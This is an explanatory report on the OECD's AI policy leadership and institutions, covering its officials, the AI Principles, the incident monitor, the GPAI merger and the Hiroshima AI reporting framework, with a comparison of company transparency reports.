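# Who leads AI policy at the OECD

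## How the OECD is run and who holds the AI posts

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), founded in 1961 and based in Paris, is an intergovernmental organisation of 38 countries, most of them wealthy. Its staff produce statistics and policy analysis on subjects from tax to schooling, and its member governments use it to compare policies and agree common standards. In May 2019 those governments adopted the first intergovernmental standard on artificial intelligence (AI). The OECD has since built a programme of AI work around that standard, including OECD.AI, an online observatory that collects national AI policies and data.

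As of December 2026, five officials form the chain of command for the OECD's AI work. Secretary-General Mathias Cormann leads the staff. The others, in descending order, are Yasushi Masaki, a Deputy Secretary-General; Jerry Sheehan, who runs the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation (the STI Directorate); Audrey Plonk, one of Sheehan's two deputies; and Sara Rendtorff-Smith, who heads the Division for AI and Emerging Digital Technologies (the AI division). Only the member governments can adopt or amend an OECD standard on AI. The officials' influence comes from what they draft, whom they bring together and what they present to those governments.

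### Council, committees and Secretariat

The Council is the OECD's decision-making body. According to the OECD's outline of its structure, it has one representative from each member country and one from the European Union, and the Secretary-General chairs it. The representatives are ambassadors for most of the year, but once a year ministers meet in their place to set priorities. The Council also appoints the Secretary-General and controls the budget. The OECD's financial statements describe a two-year Programme of Work and Budget, which members fund through compulsory and voluntary contributions.

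More than 300 committees and working groups sit below the Council, where specialists from national governments develop standards and review one another's policies. The Secretariat, a staff of more than 3,500, does the research and drafting.

The Council decides by consensus, according to an older OECD page on its governance. In practice, a text passes if no member is willing to block it. Any OECD wording on AI therefore has to be acceptable to the United States and to the 22 OECD members that belong to the European Union and are bound by its AI Act. The Secretary-General, who chairs the Council, can persuade members and suggest new wording, but cannot use a majority vote to overrule a government that refuses.

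Agreement is also needed in committees below the Council. In November 2025, for example, the Digital Policy Committee, which oversees the AI work, and a committee dealing with industry and innovation both had to approve and declassify a Secretariat paper before the OECD could publish it. Officials have more freedom when they write in their own name. Some documents are published on the Secretary-General's responsibility, with a notice that they may not reflect members' official views, and staff posts on OECD.AI carry a similar disclaimer. Such texts can influence debate but do not commit any government.

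### What a Recommendation is and how one comes about

The OECD's AI standard, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), is one of several kinds of OECD legal instrument. Its current edition explains the difference between the two main kinds, Decisions and Recommendations. A Decision is legally binding on every member except those that abstain when the Council adopts it. A Recommendation has no legal force, but it is a political commitment, and the governments that adhere to it, which can include non-members, are expected to do their best to put it into practice. A government that falls short may face awkward questions from its peers, but the Recommendation gives nobody the power to penalise it.

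The AI Principles consist of ten points. Five apply to everyone who builds or uses AI: inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values; transparency; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The other five are advice to governments on research funding, the wider AI ecosystem, regulation, skills and jobs, and international co-operation.

In May 2018 the Digital Policy Committee, then called the Committee on Digital Economy Policy, agreed to set up an informal expert group. More than 50 people joined, from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, and the group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee used the group's final paper as the basis for a draft Recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the resulting text at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. Ministers adopted it in the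 Council on 22 May.

Later changes skipped the first stage because the committee by then had a permanent body for AI. In early 2022, according to the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024), it made an informal group on national AI policies an official Working Party on AI Governance, known as AIGO. On 16 October 2023 the committee and the working party approved a new definition of an "AI system" in a joint session, partly to make clear that the Recommendation covers systems that generate content. The Council adopted it on 8 November, just over three weeks later, which suggests that consensus can be quick, at least when the change is narrow and the officials who must agree already work together. A broader revision followed on 3 May 2024, after the committee had reviewed the text's first five years. Its additions included a provision that people should be able to override, repair or shut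 down a system that risks causing undue harm.

In the Recommendation's closing clauses, the Council instructs the Digital Policy Committee, acting through AIGO, to write practical guidance, run a forum where governments exchange experience, and report back by May 2029, within five years of the latest revision. The Council invites the Secretary-General, along with the adhering governments, only to disseminate the text. That is a very small formal role, but the committee consists largely of officials who also have duties in their national ministries, and it depends on the Secretariat for analysis, data and drafts.

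### The officials, from Cormann down

Mathias Cormann became Secretary-General in June 2021, after serving as Australia's finance minister from 2013 to 2020. The Council has since reappointed him for a second and final five-year term, which began on 1 June 2026 and runs until the end of May 2031. The Council decides by consensus, and Mexico's ambassador, Sybel Galván Gómez, led two months of consultations among the members before it made the decision, according to the OECD's announcement. In September 2026 Cormann spoke publicly about AI and unemployment, according to *Генсек ОЭСР рассказал об эффектах от внедрения ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. AI is one of dozens of subjects a Secretary-General handles, and others do most of the supervision.

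The first of these is Yasushi Masaki, who took office on 1 December 2025. The OECD appointed him together with František Ruzicka of Slovakia, and they joined two serving deputies, Fabrizia Lapecorella and Mary Beth Goodman. Masaki's portfolio covers trade and agriculture, financial and enterprise affairs, and science, technology and innovation. According to the OECD's biography, he also oversees work on digital transformation and AI across the organisation.

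Masaki spent more than 40 years in Japan's foreign ministry. He ran its division for disputes at the World Trade Organization, helped negotiate trade agreements with Australia, China and Korea, and was ambassador to the European Union and then to Indonesia. He was also once responsible for OECD affairs in the ministry's economic bureau. His background is in trade negotiation more than technology, which may not be a handicap in a job that depends on getting governments to agree.

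Jerry Sheehan has directed the STI Directorate since 2023. The National Library of Medicine announced the appointment that April in *Jerry Sheehan, Deputy Director of Policy and External Affairs* (2023). Sheehan had worked at the library, part of the US National Institutes of Health, on public access to publicly funded research. He had also served twice in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

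He was a senior economist on the OECD's staff from 2000 to 2006, and he has also chaired its working party on innovation and technology policy, one of the bodies through which governments direct that staff. The OECD's undated biography still lists him as director. His directorate covers science, industry and innovation as well as digital policy, so AI is only part of his job too.

Audrey Plonk is responsible for digital policy. The OECD's *Audrey Plonk*, an undated speaker profile, lists her responsibilities as data governance and data flows, AI and emerging technologies, online security and safety, and connectivity. She returned to the OECD from the chipmaker Intel in 2019 and ran the digital economy policy division until 2023.

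Sara Rendtorff-Smith, head of the AI division since January 2026, is the most senior of the five people who work only on AI and other new technologies. The OECD's conference profile, *Sara Rendtorff-Smith*, lists AI governance, quantum technologies and immersive technologies in her remit. She was previously chief adviser on technology, peace and security at Denmark's mission to the United Nations in New York. Before that, she led applied research on AI policy and data-driven governance at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Her OECD staff biography also lists nearly two decades of humanitarian, peacekeeping and development work, including postings in Afghanistan, Mali and South Sudan.

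Her deputy, Karine Perset, has worked on AI at the OECD for much longer and was acting head of the division before Rendtorff-Smith arrived. Many web pages still give Perset that title. Her current OECD staff profile, *Karine Perset*, lists her as deputy head, in charge of OECD.AI, the expert network and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments whose work the OECD now hosts. Perset is probably a better first contact than anyone above her for questions about how a particular OECD AI tool or report came about.

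### The government side

The Digital Policy Committee and AIGO answer to the member governments, and their chairs are not Secretariat staff. The committee had five subsidiary bodies in January 2026, according to the OECD's online guide to its committees. One of them, AIGO, sets the direction of the AI work. It supervises the measurement of AI on OECD.AI, reviews national policies and commissions studies of emerging technologies.

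The working party's delegates are mainly the officials who handle AI policy in their own countries. According to the OECD's *About AIGO*, the European Commission also takes part, as do four outside groups representing business, trade unions, civil society and internet engineers. An informal network of experts advises the working party. Governments and the outside groups nominate most of the network's members, but the Secretariat can add others to balance expertise, region and gender. This gives the Secretariat modest influence, because the experts' advice feeds into what governments later discuss.

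Yoichi Iida, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, is the most recent chair of the Digital Policy Committee on record. Iida was chair by 2022, when the OECD interviewed its committee chairs, and Digital Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion*, a later conference record, lists Iida under the same title. The most recent AIGO chair on record is Juraj Čorba, a digital regulation expert at Slovakia's informatisation ministry who led the country's expert-level negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention. The OECD's *Juraj Čorba*, a speaker profile from 2024, lists Čorba as AIGO's chair. These records are too old to establish who chairs either body in December 2026.

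Čorba was also a co-chair of GPAI at the time. GPAI's ministerial council is separate from the OECD Council, and ministers from Singapore and Korea chaired its meeting in February 2026, according to the OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting Co-Chairs' Summary Statement 2026* (2026).

### AI work in other directorates

Much of the OECD's work on AI happens outside the STI Directorate. The Directorate for Employment, Labour and Social Affairs studies how AI affects jobs. Stefano Scarpetta led it from 2013 until 1 April 2026, when he became the OECD's Chief Economist. The OECD (2026) announced the appointment in February. He now runs the Economics Department after years of work on AI and labour markets. Mark Pearson was acting director of the employment directorate in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Mark Pearson* (2026).

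In education, the OECD runs PISA, its international tests of 15-year-olds. The 2029 round will include an assessment of media and AI literacy, which will check whether students have had the chance to learn to use digital and AI tools critically, according to the OECD's *PISA 2029 Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy*. The public governance directorate looks at how governments use AI. Its Digital Government Outlook covers how they adopt the technology and what guardrails they put around it, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Launch OECD Digital Government Outlook*. The statistics directorate is concerned with the reliability of the OECD's own numbers. In November the OECD (2026) updated its quality rules for statistics to take account of AI and new data sources.

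Masaki comes closest to co-ordinating the OECD's AI work, but his portfolio includes only one of the directorates that do it, the STI Directorate. Employment, education, public governance and statistics are outside his portfolio, so his oversight of AI across the organisation must rely more on persuasion than on line management.

The OECD also co-ordinates its work through the committees. The *Corporate Reform and Management Excellence Agenda* (2026), a progress report for the June ministerial meeting, calls the organisation's structure "decentralised" and treats that as a strength worth keeping. Committees must now submit collaboration plans with their draft work programmes. Their chairs hold more joint discussions in the Council, and a Priority Fund pays for projects that cut across departments. None of these measures is specific to AI or puts one official in charge of it. If the employment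 and digital committees want different things from a study of AI at work, their member governments have to settle the disagreement, and those governments' own ministries may not have agreed on it either.

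## From Gurría to Cormann: who built the AI work and what they argued

Cormann inherited the AI programme from Angel Gurría, who led the OECD from 2006 to 2021. Andrew Wyckoff ran the STI Directorate when the work on AI began, with a Technology Foresight Forum on AI in 2016 and a conference the next year called "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies". According to the OECD's background note to the Recommendation, staff and governments concluded from this early work that people would trust and adopt AI only if governments created a stable policy environment across borders. The idea that trust comes before adoption has recurred throughout the programme since then.

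### The group that drafted the Principles

Wonki Min, vice-minister at Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, chaired the expert group that began work in 2018. He also chaired the Committee on Digital Economy Policy, to which the group reported. The group was called AIGO, a name the permanent working party later took over.

The OECD lists 55 participants, 33 of them from the delegations of governments or the European Commission, though a few of these were academics whom governments had sent. Business had four seats, including one each for Microsoft and IBM, and trade unions had two. Marc Rotenberg of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, was one of two civil society delegates. The invited experts included Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, and Verity Harding of DeepMind. Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates took part without being OECD members,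 and the Emirates' AI ministry hosted one of the meetings.

Two subgroups worked on definitions. Javier Juárez Mojica, a commissioner at Mexico's telecoms regulator, and Marko Grobelnik, a Slovenian AI researcher, moderated the subgroup on what AI is. Jim Kurose, who handled AI at the White House science office, and Nozha Boujemaa of the French research institute INRIA moderated the one on the stages of an AI system's life cycle.

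Forty-two countries signed up to the OECD's AI principles in May 2019. According to AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019), they were the 36 countries then in the OECD plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. At the Osaka summit in June, G20 leaders welcomed G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD text. That took the ideas to China, India and Russia, which are in the G20 but not the OECD, although it did not make them adherents to the Recommendation.

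### What governments agreed to

The first of the five values, inclusive growth and well-being, means that AI should extend what people can do, reduce inequality and protect the environment. The second covers human rights and democratic values, including privacy, non-discrimination and labour rights, and calls for safeguards such as human oversight. The third, transparency, means telling people when they are dealing with an AI system and giving those it harms enough information to challenge the result. The fourth is that systems must be robust, secure and safe under foreseeable misuse as well as normal use. The fifth, accountability, requires organisations to keep track of the data and decisions behind a system and to manage its risks at every stage.

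The recommendations to governments are more economic. Governments should fund long-term research and open datasets, and widen access to data and computing power. They should let developers test systems in controlled environments, and review regulations to encourage innovation and competition. They should also train workers and support those displaced by AI. The last recommendation, on international co-operation, includes common technical standards and indicators for comparing countries.

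Much of this is qualified. Developers should explain the logic behind an output "where feasible and useful", and several other duties apply "as appropriate" or in line with the state of the art. Such phrases make it easier for dozens of governments to agree, but they also make it hard to show that anyone has broken a principle.

The definition of an AI system is firmer. It currently covers any machine-based system that "infers" from the input it receives what output to produce. The output can be a prediction, a recommendation, a decision or content such as text, and it must be able to affect either the physical world or a virtual one. Systems vary in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment. "Infers" is the most important word, because it arguably excludes conventional software that only follows fixed instructions.

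The 2023 revision changed that definition in other ways besides adding generated content. A system's objectives can now be implicit, which suits a model that learned from data and whose exact goal nobody wrote down. The input can come from humans or machines. Governments also replaced "real" environments with "physical" ones, to match the language of other international bodies, and recognised that some systems keep changing after release.

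In 2024 governments revised the Principles themselves. The OECD (2024) said they did so because of general-purpose and generative AI, and that the Principles needed to address privacy, intellectual property, safety and the integrity of information more directly. The new text covers misinformation, deliberate and accidental misuse, and environmental sustainability. It also calls for companies to work with their suppliers and users to manage risk, and puts more weight on making national rules compatible, since many more such rules existed by then.

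Those changes followed a five-year review, in which the OECD (2024) found the Recommendation "fit for purpose overall". That finding deserves some caution because the officials responsible for the Recommendation were largely assessing their own work. The Digital Policy Committee prepared the review through AIGO, partly from a questionnaire to AIGO's own delegates.

### Adherents, and laws that use the definition

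At least 48 parties now adhere to the Recommendation. The 46 adherents at the end of 2023 were the 38 OECD members and Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. The European Union had joined by May 2024. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025), which counted ten adherents from outside the OECD, a total that fits if it includes the EU. The OECD's overview of the Principles still listed 47 adherents in August 2026, which looks out of date.

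An absolute monarchy has therefore endorsed a text on human rights and democratic values. Governments give up little by adhering to principles that nobody can enforce, so the number of adherents is a poor measure of what the Principles have changed.

Their use in law is better evidence. The OECD noted in its review that the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both use its 2023 definition. A definition from a non-binding Recommendation therefore helps determine which products fall under a binding European law. The OECD also lists the United States and the United Nations among those that use its definition and its account of the AI lifecycle in rules or guidance.

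Many governments have also borrowed more loosely from the OECD's work. Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on the Principles for their national strategies or governance frameworks, and Israel and the United Kingdom apply cross-sector principles that reflect them. The US standards agency NIST used the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems in its guide to managing AI risk. It is difficult to know how much of this would have happened anyway, since most governments that write an AI strategy want research funding and skilled workers regardless of the Recommendation.

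### Plonk, Perset and the observatory

Audrey Plonk became head of the digital economy policy division the year ministers adopted the Principles, so she probably had more influence on what followed than on the original text. She had previously worked at the OECD on malicious software and critical infrastructure protection, then spent more than ten years at Intel, where she led a global team on subjects including data, AI and autonomous driving, and advised the company on its China strategy. As division head, she was responsible for leading two committees and six working parties, according to her OECD profile.

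Within that division, Karine Perset ran the OECD.AI observatory and its network of experts, both of which went live in February 2020. She had been counsellor to the STI Directorate and an adviser to the committee through which governments take part in ICANN, which co-ordinates internet domain names.

The core of OECD.AI is a database of national policies. Twice a year the OECD invites a contact point in each participating country to fill in a structured survey describing each policy, its budget and the groups it is meant for. When Perset spoke to the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch technology-assessment institute, some time before November 2021, the database held more than 600 policies from 60 countries and the EU (*Policy experiments are important to provide controlled and transparent AI systems*). By January 2024 it held 1,020 from 70 jurisdictions, and 41 adherents had a national AI strategy.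 Because governments supply the entries, the database is a better guide to which policies they have announced than to which have worked.

### How the incident monitor counts

In 2023 the OECD added a monitor of harm caused by AI. It defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these.

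The counting is largely automatic, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news-tracking service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. A small language model discards the ones that seem irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. If two out of three articles describe a hazard, the event is labelled a hazard even if it was first classified as an incident. Another model adds details such as the country and the severity of the harm, and compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already recorded, to avoid counting it twice.

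The monitor can only pick up what journalists report, and the OECD does not verify the articles. The OECD's description of the method gives two different daily averages for incidents and hazards, about 10 in one place and 30 in another. In February 2026 Cormann told the India AI Impact Summit that the monthly average had risen from 92 in 2022 to 324 in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026). The 2025 figure works out to about 11 a day, which fits the lower average.

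Cormann called the increase dramatic, but specified that these were incidents "reported by the media". The current method dates from November 2024, so any comparison with 2022 depends on how well the OECD has reclassified its older records. Coverage of AI has also grown enormously, and incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, according to the OECD's note on the monitor. The figures show that many more harmful or risky events now reach the press, but not whether a typical AI system has become more dangerous.

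The data may be more useful for comparing different kinds of harm. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks which are gaining or losing a share of the coverage. Even then, a theme's share may fall only because editors have lost interest in it.

### The OECD.AI Index

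The OECD.AI Index, released in February 2026, compares how far countries have put the Recommendation into practice. The technical paper (OECD, 2026) describes 28 indicators, grouped under the five recommendations to governments. Statisticians put the indicators on a common scale, estimate missing values, and weight and combine the results. Jerry Sheehan and Plonk gave the project strategic direction, and AIGO and the Digital Policy Committee discussed drafts. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, helped fund both the index and the incident monitor.

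Scores in any composite index depend on its weights, and part of the score for a country with patchy data will come from estimates. A larger limitation is that the Index is based on the recommendations to governments, not the five values. It can measure research investment or skills far more easily than whether people can challenge a decision an AI system made about them, so a government could score well and still have a poor record on rights.

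Governments notice rankings. When Saudi Arabia adhered to the Recommendation, the Saudi Gazette also reported that the kingdom ranked third in the world on OECD.AI, but did not explain what the ranking measured. The OECD has since tried to offer advice alongside the scores. In June 2026 it launched an AI Policy Toolkit, which gives policy options and real-world examples to governments that have principles but are unsure how to apply them, according to Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments*.

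### Growth, rights and safety in the leaders' words

When Gurría presented the Principles in 2019, he mainly emphasized trust. In the OECD's announcement, he said governments were responsible for making sure that AI systems respected people's values and laws, so that people could trust that their safety and privacy would come first. Wyckoff and Plonk are easier to judge by the programme they ran than by their speeches.

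Perset was wary of early regulation. "We should move slowly", she told the Rathenau Instituut, because strict rules can hold back innovations that make a technology safer, such as tools for detecting bias. She preferred experiments that governments could expand, change or abandon depending on the results. She thought a voluntary ethical code could be enough for low-risk uses, but that higher-risk uses needed disclosure and ways of making companies comply.

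By September 2025 her emphasis had moved towards common safeguards. In an interview with the podcaster Kevin Werbach, she argued that the same algorithms were spreading through every sector and creating shared risks, and that countries without aligned safeguards could repeat one another's mistakes. The two positions are compatible, but in the later one delay is itself a risk. OECD staff had used much stronger language in a post introducing the incident monitor, warning that failure to deal with AI's risks "could push our democracies to the breaking point".

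Cormann usually begins with growth. In India he opened with an estimate that AI could add up to one percentage point a year to labour productivity in OECD and G20 countries over the next decade. That upper estimate assumes strong adoption and, if sustained for ten years, would make an hour of work about 10% more productive. He described the OECD's advice as "pro-innovation, pro-adoption, and pro-safety". He also said that about 27% of employment is in the occupations at highest risk of automation, and that only 23% of adults with low literacy skills take part in relevant AI training, compared with 61% of those with higher skills. He does not mention human rights or democratic values in Digital Watch's rough transcript.

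Cormann's writing later in 2026 had the same priority. In *G7 France*, a collection of essays for the Évian summit, he called for reforms to speed up the adoption of technology and raise productivity. In September he argued that AI could lift productivity, wages and living standards in Europe, but only if Europe moved quickly to support its use. The headline of that Euronews article, *Europe cannot afford to miss AI transformation, with fiscal dividend within reach* (2026), also pointed to a benefit for public finances.

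Some of this difference comes from the occasion. Gurría was launching a statement of values, while Cormann, a former finance minister, was often addressing governments worried about weak growth. The economic case wasn't new either, since the preamble to the Recommendation already refers to preserving "economic incentives to innovate" and making trustworthiness a competitive advantage. Under Cormann, governments also strengthened the safety provisions, and the Secretariat started counting incidents.

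If governments follow Cormann's advice to adopt AI quickly and Perset's earlier advice to regulate it slowly, many people will be using AI systems before binding rules are in place. Until those rules exist, their protection would depend heavily on what companies agree to do voluntarily.

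## The case for voluntary co-operation: the GPAI merger and the Hiroshima reports

The OECD's leaders think voluntary commitments can achieve a good deal, provided they are public and easy to compare. In February 2025, the OECD invited AI developers to start reporting on how they manage risk. Cormann said at the time that the OECD was committed to "transparency, comparable reporting and co-operation", which would ultimately build trust in AI systems, according to African Eye Report's *OECD Launches Global Framework to Monitor Application of G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. The OECD applies this approach to governments through GPAI, and to companies through the Hiroshima reporting framework, a public questionnaire.

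### Why GPAI started, and why it merged

France and Canada announced GPAI in 2019. Fourteen countries and the European Union established it on 15 June 2020, according to the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). The founders wanted policymakers and leading AI experts to talk regularly, to "bridge the gap between theory and practice" (OECD, 2024). They didn't set out to write new principles because the AI Principles already existed. India and Singapore were among the founders, although neither belongs to the OECD.

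The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat from the start, but the two organisations ran separate groups of experts. By 2024 GPAI had four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The OECD had six, on data and privacy, risk and accountability, incidents, AI futures, computing and climate, and an AI index. A specialist in data governance could reasonably have joined either network, and a government that belonged to both organisations had to staff two sets of meetings.

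GPAI's members had to settle its future because the agreement hosting its secretariat at the OECD was running out. According to a GPAI concept note (GPAI, 2024), Canada, France and the OECD had agreed to host the secretariat there until December 2023. Members failed to negotiate a replacement and extended the arrangement to 30 June 2024. A working group, initially of 18 members, then met five times and proposed two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or merge with the OECD's AI work and keep its name. GPAI's Executive Council chose the merger on 7 March 2024.

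The secretariat argued that a merged body would cut costs and duplication and let more countries take part. It was already based at the OECD, so it was hardly a neutral adviser, although the members made the decision. Some members seem to have worried about losing influence. They wanted GPAI to keep its identity, and one member's request led to clearer wording on equal treatment and on who would oversee the budget. Ministers then had two days to comment on the final text, and silence counted as approval. The merger became public at a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July, under India's chairmanship.

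### How GPAI works now

The Plenary makes most of GPAI's decisions. It meets at least twice a year and, by consensus, agrees the work programme and budget, approves reports for publication and admits new members. The Steering Group prepares proposals between those meetings but cannot make decisions. The GPAI Council, in which ministers normally meet once a year, gives general direction and endorses the Plenary's work. Business, trade unions, civil society and technical bodies can speak in the Plenary but cannot block a decision.

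More than 500 experts advise the partnership, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. Three expert centres, each funded by its host country, support them: Inria in Paris, CEIMIA in Montreal and NICT in Tokyo. Each centre has a seat on the Steering Group and can propose practical projects, such as pilots of an AI application. It needs the Plenary's approval to publish the results under GPAI's name.

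Korea and Singapore became co-chairs in 2026, according to IANS's *S. Korean science minister co-chairs global AI partnership meeting in India* (2026). Bae Kyunghoon, Korea's deputy prime minister and science minister, and Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, chaired the GPAI Council in New Delhi on 20 February. Under the 2024 rules, the Plenary chooses the chairs each year, and the same chairs lead all three bodies.

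A country outside the OECD can therefore lead GPAI's work, as India did in 2024 and Singapore does now. India gains a say in what GPAI publishes about the AI Principles, but it has no vote on their wording because it has no seat on the OECD Council.

At the February meeting, ministers mostly asked for evidence and practical tools. According to GPAI (2026), their priorities included live data on computing capacity and AI investment, the AI Policy Toolkit, and a study of AI in agriculture. They also wanted wider participation in the Hiroshima reporting framework and more analysis of AI agents, which are systems that can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The Secretariat is responsible for much of this work.

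A country that wants to join must adhere to the Recommendation, show that it actively promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate knowledgeable experts. It also pays annual dues of 20,000 euros, which is very little for a government. The vote is probably harder, because any existing member can block an applicant.

The merged partnership began with 44 countries: the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. India, Senegal and Serbia had not adhered to the Recommendation, but GPAI's own terms of reference contained the same principles, word for word, and that was enough for existing members. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the total to 46 countries plus the EU. The OECD said in 2024 that it hoped to attract developing and emerging economies, but progress has been slow. Only two countries joined in about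 a year and a half, and both are high-income.

### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

In 2023 the G7 countries, under Japan's presidency, agreed the Hiroshima code of conduct, which lists 11 actions for organisations developing advanced AI. A company could promise to follow it, but outsiders had no standard way to find out what it had done. The next year, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to develop ways of monitoring how companies applied the code, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), published by the UK government. Twenty organisations from ten countries took part in a pilot between July and September 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*.

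The OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025, with pledges from 13 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its questions cover seven themes:

1. identifying and evaluating risks
2. managing risks and information security
3. reporting publicly on advanced AI systems
4. organisational governance and handling incidents
5. helping people recognise AI-generated content and trace its origin
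6. research and investment in safety
7. advancing human and global interests

Supporters say that a company that has to answer detailed questions in public must first find out what its own teams are doing. They say other companies can then copy good practices, and customers and governments can compare the answers. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, says organisations that took part found it helped them build internal capacity and co-ordinate. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, a November 2026 post by Sara Rendtorff-Smith and two colleagues in the AI division, gives similar aims: trust, learning from peers and international consistency.

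The scheme also suits companies that operate in many countries, because the OECD has matched its questions to several existing approaches to risk management, so a company should be able to reuse much of what it writes. Salesforce argues that the framework reduces fragmentation in AI governance and can make transparency a competitive advantage, according to the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. As a modest reward for taking part, the OECD lists participants under a Hiroshima "brand" on its website, though it warns that this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

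None of these benefits depends on governments agreeing a common law, which is a large part of the scheme's appeal for the OECD.

### One question, answered by two companies

The 2025 questionnaire began by asking how an organisation defines or classifies AI risks, including "unreasonable" ones. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) named three capabilities that the company tracks in its most advanced models. Two are the ability to significantly help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the ability to significantly help them carry out highly disruptive cyberattacks. The third is the ability to complete expert-level tasks, including AI research, without human help.

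Microsoft said it may deploy a model rated low or medium risk with appropriate safeguards, while one rated high or critical risk needs further review and stronger protections before release. If the company finds a risk that it cannot reduce enough, it will pause development and deployment until it can. It has separate rules for "sensitive uses", such as systems that could affect people's safety or human rights. Staff must report these uses to its Office of Responsible AI.

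The next question was how the organisation finds risks in practice. Microsoft described an automated test in which one AI model plays a hostile user and talks to the system being tested, while another model scores the conversations. Human experts write the scoring instructions, and staff compare the model's scores with human ones to see whether the instructions need changing. Microsoft also admitted that methods for evaluating generative AI are immature and that many widely used benchmarks translate poorly to real-world settings.

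These answers are useful because Microsoft has put a rule about pausing on the public record, and others can hold it to that rule. But in its answer on classifying risks, the company did not say how it had rated any particular model, so readers can't judge how strictly it applies the scale.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same opening question with a single sentence, which sends readers to the "Risk Identification" section of the company's online Transparency Hub. It handles most of the questionnaire this way. Anthropic had already published material on these subjects and may not have wanted to repeat it, but referring readers elsewhere makes comparison harder, and web pages change. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, part of that hub, now describes how the company complies with SB 53, a California law passed months after it filed the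 report. A reader who follows the report's directions today will find different text from what was there in April 2025.

### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new questionnaire has recommended questions for each of three types of organisation: those that develop models, those that build applications on them and those that put AI into use. According to the OECD (2026), a simpler format should make reporting easier for small and medium-sized enterprises.

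Several questions in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* now combine tick boxes with written answers. In the question on classifying risks, an organisation can tick boxes to show that it keeps its own list of risk types, sets capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, follows an outside framework or consults outside experts. It is then asked to explain in writing how it decides that a severe risk has become "unreasonable". The framework also has questions about agents, including how organisations assess the risks when several agents interact.

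This should make the answers much easier to count. A company can still link to its own website, but it also has to tick boxes that mean the same thing for everyone. A tick alone is weak evidence, because a company with a short internal list of risks and one with a detailed, regularly tested system could both tick the first box.

Microsoft belonged to the informal, OECD-led task force that developed version 2.0, according to IT Brief Australia. Involving companies is reasonable because they know which questions they can answer sensibly. But it means at least one company answering the questions also helped to write them.

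Yasushi Masaki, the Deputy Secretary-General, argued for the new version in a statement from the OECD (2026), saying that letting a broad range of organisations share their practices would contribute to "the adoption of AI across industries, sectors and firms of all sizes". Cormann had used an almost identical sentence at the 2025 launch, but gave the benefit as "the responsible development, deployment and use of advanced AI systems". Masaki also spoke of organisations' focus on "security" where Cormann had said "safety". Two press releases are limited evidence, and version 2.0 covers dangerous capabilities more than Masaki's statement might suggest, but the change fits the growing emphasis on adoption in Cormann's own speeches.

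### Who has reported

Twenty-five organisations published reports in 2025. Between June and September 2026, 31 organisations submitted reports, which the OECD published on 2 October. Four more reports appeared in November, all from organisations much less well known than the leading AI developers. At least 15 of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 did so again in 2026.

The table covers some of the best-known AI developers, using the OECD's list of reports published up to 19 November 2026.

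| Developer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reported | Reported |
| Microsoft | Reported | Reported |
| OpenAI | Reported | Reported |
| Google | Reported | Appears to have reported |
| Amazon | Reported | Pledged, but no report yet |
| Cohere | No report | Reported |
| Mistral AI | No report | Pledged, but no report yet |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba | No report | No report |

No Chinese organisation is on the list. This may not be entirely by choice, since the 2025 rules required participants to be based in an eligible jurisdiction.

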